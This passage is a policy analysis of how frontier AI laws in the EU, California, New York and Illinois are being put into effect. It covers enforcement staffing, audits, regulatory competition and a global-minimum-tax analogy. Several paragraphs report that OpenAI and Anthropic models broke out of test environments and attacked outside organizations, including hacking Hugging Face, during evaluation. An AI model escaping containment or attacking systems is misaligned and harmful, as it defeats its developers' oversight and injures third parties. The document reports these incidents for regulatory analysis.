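The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Frontier developers still have to assess risks, report incidents and secure their models, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce those duties on schedule.

The Commission was partly responsible for the delay. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* notes that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that the technical standards were also late. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues that the Omnibus postponed them without fixing them. If that's right, the same arguments will come up again in 2027 and the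 EU may move the dates again.

Postponing one duty can also slow work on others. Pakosta blamed Estonia's delay partly on the EU's decision to change the law, although the Omnibus came almost a year after the deadline Estonia missed.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office began enforcement with 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Epoch AI's count from May, mentioned earlier, implies about 18 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, or roughly two people per model. The same staff also read incident reports, answer companies' questions and prepare cases. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, and expects the office to mostly react to complaints until then.

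The office sent its first information requests in late August, less than a month after its powers began. (Mätzler dates them August 24 and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* August 29.) One set covered safety, including how companies secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how companies monitor them after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

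Officials need a way to check the documents they receive in response to those requests. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Until the environments are ready, the office will depend heavily on evaluations by the developers and the testers they choose.

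The Commission's first serious case under the EU's AI Act will probably concern two incidents from the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had attacked three organizations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

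The case would test the Act's exclusion for research and development, because both incidents happened before release or during internal evaluation. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may treat them as failures of risk assessment. If a court disagreed, the Commission would have much less power over the tests in which these breakouts occurred than over models on sale.

Ordinary people can do little to start a case against a frontier developer. The AI Office has an online complaints tool, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on those models have their own channel, and employees and contractors can report anonymously. The office has only 36 staff, so it will probably learn more from a few insiders than from its own routine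 checks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, but outsiders can check very little of what the state has done to carry it out. Anyone can read the safety frameworks that developers publish, but incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of them until January 1, 2027. The attorney general seems not to have announced any penalty under the law.

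The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known accusation in February 2026. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

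The breakouts in July also show how much a state's knowledge of incidents depends on how its law defines them. Nobody was reported killed or injured, so the breakouts would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. The law's clause on deceiving developers excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably had no duty to report the attacks to California, where both are based, even though the EU was asking them for details.

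xAI's safety framework reveals little, and Bullock calls it "barebones", but it complies with SB 53 because the law sets no minimum level of detail. An inspector who checked only whether xAI had published a framework would mark the company as compliant.

A better test is whether an outsider could use the framework to catch the company breaking it. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives useful help with a listed set of weapons tasks, and another promises to apply "appropriate safeguards". A regulator could test the first promise, but the second developer could defend almost anything it did. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI's framework was at least specific enough for the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking it. Minimum standards for frameworks would help, but California has given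 no agency the power to set them.

New York's Department of Financial Services has until January to prepare for the new law. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator can use its rulemaking power to supervise California software companies as closely as the federal government could. But since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and in January 2025 it fined PayPal $2 million for cybersecurity failures. In the law's first weeks, signs of readiness will include whether developers have a form to file, a fee schedule and a named official to call.

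Illinois has the most ambitious law, and probably the hardest to carry out. The yearly audits it requires must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors must have "demonstrated competence". AI safety auditing has no equivalent of the professional bodies that define such terms for financial auditors, or of the federal board that inspects financial audit firms. Bullock points out that the law gives no Illinois agency explicit power to fill in the details, and that the state has little capacity to run a technical program for companies based elsewhere.

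Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed and the problem is that a state has to carry them out. That seems right, though Illinois has until 2028 to prepare. It could publish guidance on what a good audit contains, even if the guidance isn't binding, and draw on California's planned register of AI auditors. The attorney general could also take action against a developer whose first audit was plainly inadequate, as a warning to others.

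Federal officials may be better equipped than Illinois to run audits but less willing to act on them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it write rules for auditors. But Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns.

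### What late directives look like

The EU has decades of records on governments that adopt common rules and then fall behind in carrying them out. A directive sets a deadline for each country to write the rule into its own law. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes letters the Commission sent in September 2026 to countries that had missed recent deadlines. Only Italy had fully adopted the rules on hydrogen and gas markets on time, and no country had done so for those on industrial pollution. Eighteen countries were late in adopting the right to repair household products.

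Most governments that miss the deadline for adopting a law adopt it later. The average share of EU single-market directives that countries had failed to adopt on time fell from 6.3% in 1997 to about 1% in 2008, helped by a public scoreboard. A delay of a few months in setting up a national AI authority is therefore weak evidence that a government means to ignore the law, while a delay of more than a year with no bill in parliament is better evidence.

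Prompt adoption can also be misleading. Falkner and Treib (2008) studied how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia carried out EU employment directives. The four countries adopted the laws fairly well, but their courts and labor inspectors often failed to enforce them, a result Falkner and Treib called "dead letters". A scoreboard that counts adopted laws would have ranked these countries above slower ones that enforced what they passed.

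### How bank regulators grade one another

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own rules. Since 2012 the committee has sent teams of experts from other members to compare those rules with the standard. They give a grade for each part and one overall:

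- **Compliant:** the rules meet all the minimum requirements, or have no material differences from them.
- **Largely compliant:** the differences are minor and don't much affect banks' safety or fair competition.
- **Materially non-compliant:** an important requirement is missing, or the differences could materially affect banks' capital.
- **Non-compliant:** the country has not adopted the standard, or its differences could severely affect banks' capital.

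China and Switzerland were among the members that received the top overall grade in 2013. In December 2014 the committee rated the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant. One reason for the EU's grade was an exemption that let banks hold less capital against some derivatives, including many contracts with non-financial companies. The EU kept the exemption anyway. The reviews had more influence on other members, several of which corrected their rules while they were still being assessed.

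A review like this can reveal a missing duty, a narrower definition or an extra exemption. It would easily show that California gives developers longer than New York does to report an incident. It is a much worse way to judge what supervisors and companies do. Switzerland got its top grade for its capital rules, and Credit Suisse still had more capital than those rules required shortly before the government arranged its rescue in March 2023. The bank had suffered years of scandals and poor management, and customers were withdrawing their money.

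The Basel Committee has tried to check how banking rules are applied as well as how they are written. In a 2013 study, it asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same loans. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Frontier AI regulators could do something similar by all reviewing the same incident report and safety framework, then comparing what they would ask, how long they took and whether they would act. This would test the regulators' staff as well as the law, at little cost and without access to any company's secrets.

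In a peer review, a government may grade another country leniently this year if it expects that country to review it next year. Publishing the evidence behind each grade makes this harder, although security agencies will object to publishing some of it.

### An index of 24 countries

Researchers can instead grade countries from public documents, as they did for the World Internet Conference report cited earlier on incident reporting. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether its law requires AI incidents to be reported. The answers feed into 22 indicators in six groups, and each country gets a tier from S (the best) to D on each indicator. The report gives no overall score or ranking.

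The tiers for incident reporting show how this works:

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A reporting channel, a legal duty, arrangements to share information and a record of handling a real incident, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and a record of handling a real incident since 2024 |
| B | A channel, a duty or sharing arrangements; or records of both handling incidents and responding to ones in public databases |
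| C | One of those two kinds of record |
| D | None of these |

A country cannot earn tier A on this indicator with a law alone. There must also be evidence that officials have dealt with an actual incident. Only six of the 24 countries reached tier A or S, compared with 16 for setting technical standards. Across all the indicators on institutions, 51% of results were in the top two tiers, compared with 36% for verification and compliance. As in the EU record, governments were better at creating rules and bodies than at checking companies.

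Some of the index's other choices are less helpful. A country that has a reporting channel and a legal duty but has had no incident gets a B, the same grade as a country with only an online form. Handling one incident can count as much as handling a hundred. The index measures whether a government has published a budget for AI governance but not whether the budget is big enough, so an office with 36 staff and one with 160 could get the same result on that measure.

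A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. This favors governments that publish a lot, and may partly explain why rich countries did better. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so France gets credit for the AI Act although its national authorities had still only been proposed in June. State laws can count too, so California can improve the result for the whole United States.

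The report's independence is also a concern because its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax, Chinese AI developers with an interest in how their home government looks. There is no evidence that any company changed a result, and the contributors also include academics and safety groups from several other countries. The report publishes its questions and tier rules, so another team could repeat the work and compare results.

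### A scorecard for the EU's frontier rules

The EU has the fullest public record, so it is the best case for testing the five stages. This scorecard covers only the EU's duties for general-purpose models, as of December 5, 2026.

| Stage | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Duties applied from August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not move them | Passed |
| Named authority | The AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU | Passed |
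| Staff and money | 36 people in the evaluation unit at the start of enforcement | Weak |
| Inspection | Information requests since August; the Commission's own test environments were still in preparation in September | Partly working |
| Penalties | No fine announced; formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic planned | Too early to judge |

Four months is a short time to expect a fine. France's data regulator imposed the first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million on Google, in January 2019, eight months after the law took effect. By August 2027, a year after its powers began, the AI Office should have tested at least one frontier model itself and published a reasoned decision on the summer's breakouts, even if it decides neither company broke the law. If it has done neither, the inspection and penalty stages should count as failures.

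## Limiting competition between jurisdictions to have weaker rules

Some governments enforce a rule weakly, or never adopt it, because they fear that companies will go elsewhere. Two theories predict opposite outcomes when several governments regulate the same companies. In a race to the bottom, one government loosens its rules to attract business and its rivals follow. In the California effect, companies follow a large market's strict rules everywhere because that is easier than following different rules in each place. The political scientist David Vogel named the effect after California's car emission standards, and the law professor Anu Bradford calls the EU's version the Brussels effect.

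| Condition | Pushes rules to become | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company can escape the rule by moving | Weaker | Only if the rule depends on its headquarters or data centers |
| Moving is cheap | Weaker | Partly, since training can move more easily than research staff |
| Governments gain a lot from hosting the company | Weaker | Yes, in tax, jobs and influence |
| The market is too valuable to leave | Stricter | Yes for the EU and California, probably for New York and Illinois |
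| The regulator can enforce the rule | Stricter | Partly, since the enforcing offices are small or new |
| One product for everyone is cheaper than several | Stricter | Yes for training and security, no for release dates and features |

The last condition explains why some parts of a strict rule can spread to other jurisdictions while others don't. A developer would waste a great deal of money by training a safer model for France and a less safe one for Texas. It also can't protect a model's weights from theft in only one country, but it can easily switch off a feature for French users.

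Companies responded differently to the EU's data protection law in 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the law's reach.

### Factories, company charters and profits

Polluting industry moves in response to regulation, though less than the theory of a race to the bottom might suggest. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties that met federal air standards with counties that missed them and therefore had to regulate factories more strictly. Using 1.75 million plant records, Greenstone estimated that the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries over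 15 years, relative to the others. The national loss was smaller, because some of that production moved to other counties.

*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) followed American multinational companies from 1966 to 1999. US air pollution rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. The companies did not particularly favor poor countries when they expanded abroad. The harm from pollution can move with the factories. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, battery recycling increased in Mexico, and Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that babies born near the Mexican plants were less healthy.

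A company can change its legal home much more easily than it can move a factory. An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware, which gets at least a fifth of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

Economists disagree about whether this competition makes company law worse. Daines (2001) studied public companies from 1981 to 1996 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth up to about 5% more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Subramanian (2004) found this advantage only among smaller companies, and not after 1996. Bebchuk and Cohen (2003) found that states attracted more companies if they protected managers from takeovers. This is worrying because managers have a large say in where their companies incorporate.

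A few departures can have a large effect when a government depends on the companies that remain. Tesla, SpaceX and several other companies left Delaware in 2024 and 2025, and more considered leaving. In March 2025, the state loosened its rules on deals between companies and their controlling shareholders.

Corporate tax provides the clearest evidence that governments lower their demands on companies when other governments do. The average corporate tax rate across more than 100 jurisdictions fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2023. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. The paper attributes nearly all the fall in rates over that period to governments removing controls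 on moving capital abroad, which made it easier for companies to leave.

Companies can often benefit from a low tax rate without moving any work. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023) estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015, mostly through their accounts. Jurisdictions therefore compete hardest for what companies can move on paper. A frontier AI rule would invite the same kind of competition if it covered only developers incorporated in the jurisdiction, but not if it covered any developer with customers there.

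### How audits left two state laws and returned in a third

In July 2025, a month after a state working group recommended independent assessment, a California Assembly committee added yearly outside audits to SB 53, which originally had no audit requirement. According to the committee's analysis, available on GovBuddy, the audits would start only in 2030, to give AI auditing firms time to develop.

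The audit requirement lasted less than two months. A second analysis, from September 11, lists its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" (GovBuddy). The other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. One late change made the rules stricter by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50.

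It is hard to tell who asked for which cut. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said at a hearing recorded by CalMatters that the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders and the governor's administration. His staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they could not say who had made particular edits. Wiener had held talks with TechNet, an industry group, and Anthropic had given technical help. These accounts include no threat by a company to leave California over the audits.

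New York's RAISE Act also required audits when legislators introduced it, but it probably no longer did when the legislature passed it in June 2025. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (Lapowsky, 2025) lists the main differences between the bill that passed and Governor Kathy Hochul's proposed replacement, and audits are not among them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports instead that the legislature passed the audit requirement and that negotiators removed it later. If the requirement was gone before the vote, Hochul's decision to copy California can't explain its removal.

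Copying California's SB 53 weakened much of New York's RAISE Act. In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with SB 53's wording, and legislators negotiated the return of some of the lost provisions.

| | Bill the legislature passed | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Evidence of increased risk | A definite incident | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
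| Size test for the main duties | $100 million spent on training compute | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators also got a new state office and a requirement that developers describe in "detail" how they handle risks, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

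Lapowsky reports that one industry group spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. A political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. Hochul's office denied that donations affected the governor's decisions. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources objected that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become a ceiling. The anonymous sources also said Hochul's proposal went further than New York's own technology lobby wanted.

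New York could not attract developers by matching California's rules, and developers could not escape the RAISE Act by leaving the state, because the act covers models operated there. New York's alignment with California therefore doesn't look like an ordinary race to the bottom. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark and other bills moved toward it. Uniform rules benefit companies, but lock-in means concessions made to pass one state's law can become the starting point everywhere else.

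Illinois's 2026 frontier bill, SB 315, used California's structure but added yearly audits, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports two objections from Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of startups and small AI companies. He argued that the audits broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework, and that startups would have to spend scarce money on compliance. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the second objection is weak for now, though Kudon expects more companies to pass that threshold as the industry grows.

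The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had a better point when he complained that nothing in the first version would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as the auditor. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, accepted amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, and delayed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic and Senate Republicans were among those who had asked for changes. According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer that first becomes large after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

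OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. The split probably helped the bill pass, because legislators could see that two of the companies it would regulate accepted the burden. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement.

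By July 15 OpenAI was describing audits as part of the common baseline. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the elements that states should share. It also warns states against "policy creep" and against doing highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. MLex (2026) reports that both companies later backed California's two laws on AI auditors.

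The shared standard rose within ten months of SB 53's signing, and the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act included audits too. But the Illinois audit was fairly easy for these companies to accept, because it only checks whether they follow their own frameworks. A state that tried to set a minimum standard for those frameworks, or to revive New York's ban on releasing dangerous models, would probably meet more resistance from OpenAI.

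### Threats to leave and actual departures

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company has since opened several European offices and signed the EU's Code of Practice.

OpenAI gave a similar warning about California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom gave several reasons for vetoing the bill, so the veto doesn't show that the warning persuaded him. SB 53 later became law, and no leading developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters to escape it.

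If a law applies to any developer that sells in a jurisdiction, a developer can avoid it only by giving up its customers there. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in revenue, half of it from the United States. Illinois has about 3.7% of the country's population, so sales there might be worth $37 million a year. If the yearly audit cost $3 million, the developer would lose far more by leaving Illinois than by paying for the audit. A small state with a very expensive rule would have less bargaining power.

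Companies have delayed products in Europe much more often than they have left it.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after the US | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
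| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in March 2025, five months after the US | EU competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months after the US | No specific rule named |
| Image-reading versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 | License from September 2024 excluded companies and developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |

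All five cases began before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the disputes were about privacy or competition, so they are poor evidence that frontier safety rules drive models away. They do show that regulation can leave European customers worse off, and that companies can treat markets separately when a rule concerns a product's release.

A delay can also mean that a rule is working. Google gave users more control over their data before it released Bard in Europe. Withholding a model from Europe doesn't protect Europeans from all its risks, since someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital.

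Governments may drop planned rules for fear that companies will leave, even when no company has left or threatened to. Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill after winning the election, and Britain still has no such law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that one possible reason was fear of losing investment from companies that could easily move, especially American ones. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, argued that Britain should show "a sense of humility" toward companies that spent more on innovation than the British state did. This kind of retreat is easy to miss because no law is repealed and no office closes.

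### Where the data centers went

Data center investment has followed electricity, land, construction speed and tax breaks much more clearly than it has followed AI safety law. In 2024, xAI chose Memphis, where it could use an empty factory and start quickly. Meta chose rural Louisiana for one of its largest sites after the state exempted data centers from sales tax, and the local utility planned new gas power plants to supply the site.

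States use these tax breaks to compete hard for data centers. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data center investment that received the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it. That estimate depends on assumptions about what companies would otherwise have done, but it suggests that companies are quite flexible about where to put a data center before they build it.

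In Europe, France announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in February 2025, days after the AI Act's first bans took effect. Its large supply of nuclear power was a major attraction. Ireland has been a favorite location for American technology companies, but its grid operator severely restricted new connections around Dublin because data centers were using more than a fifth of the country's electricity. Both countries are under the same AI Act. (Announced investment is also a weak measure, because companies don't always build what they announce.)

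Data centers might still move if safety duties depended on where training took place, which they mostly don't today. A jurisdiction that required a license for every large training run could well lose some of that work to its neighbors. Governments can compete over power prices and building permits without weakening safety if the safety duties apply to the developer or its sales, wherever training takes place.

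### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Countries may also loosen rules to get ahead of rivals in AI rather than to attract companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The next month, OpenAI told the US government that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes every country less safe. The argument depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose two rival countries each have one developer. If only one country drops its safeguards, it gains a lead worth 3 and the other loses 3. Each developer without safeguards also does 2 worth of harm to both countries. (These numbers are invented.)

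| | B keeps safeguards | B drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets 1 |
| **A drops safeguards** | A gets 1, B gets −5 | A gets −4, B gets −4 |

Each country does better by dropping its safeguards, whatever the other does, so both end up at −4 instead of 0. But if the lead is worth only 1, a country that drops its safeguards alone gets −1 instead of 0, so it should keep them. It should also keep them if its rival drops its safeguards, because it then gets −3 instead of −4. In this example, dropping safeguards makes sense only if the lead is worth more than the harm a country's own developer would do to it.

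Abiri argues that a lead is worth little because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also doubts that safeguards slow companies much, citing research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. If Abiri is right, a country that drops its safeguards takes on more danger for almost no gain.

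The best reply is that even a short lead could be decisive. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a developer that is three months ahead might extend its lead. A small gap on a public benchmark also doesn't show how far apart the companies' best internal models are. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind the leading American ones.

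The strength of this reply depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours takes very little research time, so the race is a poor reason to reject the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The race is a much more serious objection to a long pause in training, or to a ban on releasing a model that a rival would release anyway.

Fast diffusion also creates a problem for Abiri's side. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a country's own safeguards offer it limited protection, because it still suffers when a rival drops its safeguards, as A does in the top right of the table. However, this is also a reason to seek a common minimum.

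### How the global minimum tax removes the reward

More than 135 countries and territories agreed in October 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. The tax doesn't depend on every tax haven cooperating, because other countries can collect the tax that a haven doesn't.

Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The rules exempt part of the profit to allow for local staff and buildings, say €10 million. The extra tax is:

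(15% − 5%) × (€100 million − €10 million) = €9 million

Three kinds of government can collect it, in this order:

1. The low-tax country can charge the €9 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, France can charge the group's parent company.
3. If France hasn't adopted the rule either, other countries where the group operates can share the €9 million, according to how many of its employees and how much of its physical property each one has.

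The group pays €14 million in total whichever government collects the extra tax. The low-tax country can no longer offer it a real advantage, and if it doesn't collect the €9 million itself, another government will. Several countries have therefore raised their own taxes. Ireland, which was known for its 12.5% rate, has charged large groups at least 15% since 2024, and Bermuda introduced its first corporate income tax, at 15%, in 2025.

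The United States objected to other countries taxing American groups in this way. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, but dropped it after the other G7 members agreed in principle to an exemption for American groups. On January 5, 2026, the wider group of countries negotiating the tax adopted the exemption. American groups no longer face the second and third charges on profits from 2026 onward, but they must still pay domestic top-up taxes.

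The official justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. But that tax lets a company average its rates across countries. If an American group earns €100 million taxed at 5% in a haven and €100 million taxed at 30% in Germany, its average rate is 17.5%. The American tax usually stops applying at roughly 14%, so the United States would probably collect nothing more. If the haven has no top-up tax, the American group avoids the €9 million that a French competitor in the same position still pays.

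The exemption therefore gives a low-tax country a reason to repeal its domestic top-up tax, or not adopt one, as a way to attract American groups. The minimum tax still works fairly well where low-tax countries have adopted the domestic tax, but it is no longer a complete backstop for companies from the United States, the world's largest economy. The countries involved plan to review the exemption's effects by 2029.

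### What an AI version would need

A frontier AI agreement could remove the reward for weak rules in a similar way. Members would agree on a short list of minimum duties, such as a safety framework, incident reports and a yearly audit. The developer's home government would enforce them first. If it had no such rules, or didn't enforce them, every member would require the developer to meet the missing duties as a condition of selling the model to its residents, wherever the model was trained.

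Suppose the San Francisco developer with $2 billion in revenue made $1.2 billion of its sales in the agreement's member countries. If it moved to a country with no frontier law, it would still need the audit to keep those sales. The new host country would have little to gain from staying unregulated, just as a haven gains little from a 5% tax rate. One member, perhaps the one with the most users, could handle the audit for all of them, so the developer wouldn't need a separate one in each country.

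Safety duties are harder to shift to another government than taxes. A tax office can collect €9 million from a subsidiary without visiting the tax haven, but a regulator in Paris cannot make a laboratory abroad secure its model weights. Members would have to refuse market access until an approved auditor had visited the laboratory. To cover models that a developer uses only internally, the agreement would also need to require any company that sells one model to include all its frontier models in its framework and audit. These rules would still not reach a developer that sold nothing to members.

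The United States could demand an exemption here too, and it would have more leverage than it had over tax because so many leading developers are American. Under the tax deal, American groups still owe top-up taxes charged in the country where they earn the profit. This suggests that an AI agreement should let each member keep imposing duties on models sold to its residents, even if members gave up supervising what developers do inside the United States. Members should also grant an exemption only while an equivalent federal law is in force. The United States could point to its own minimum tax in the tax negotiations, but it has no federal frontier AI law to offer in exchange.

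Members could also promise not to weaken their rules to attract developers. Trade agreements already contain such promises about labor and environmental law, but they are hard to enforce. In 2017 an arbitration panel rejected an American complaint that Guatemala was failing to enforce its labor laws. The panel found failures at several workplaces, but the United States had not proved, as the agreement required, a sustained pattern that affected trade. An AI agreement should therefore prohibit members from weakening their rules below the common minimum, so that nobody has to prove why a government did so or which company benefited.
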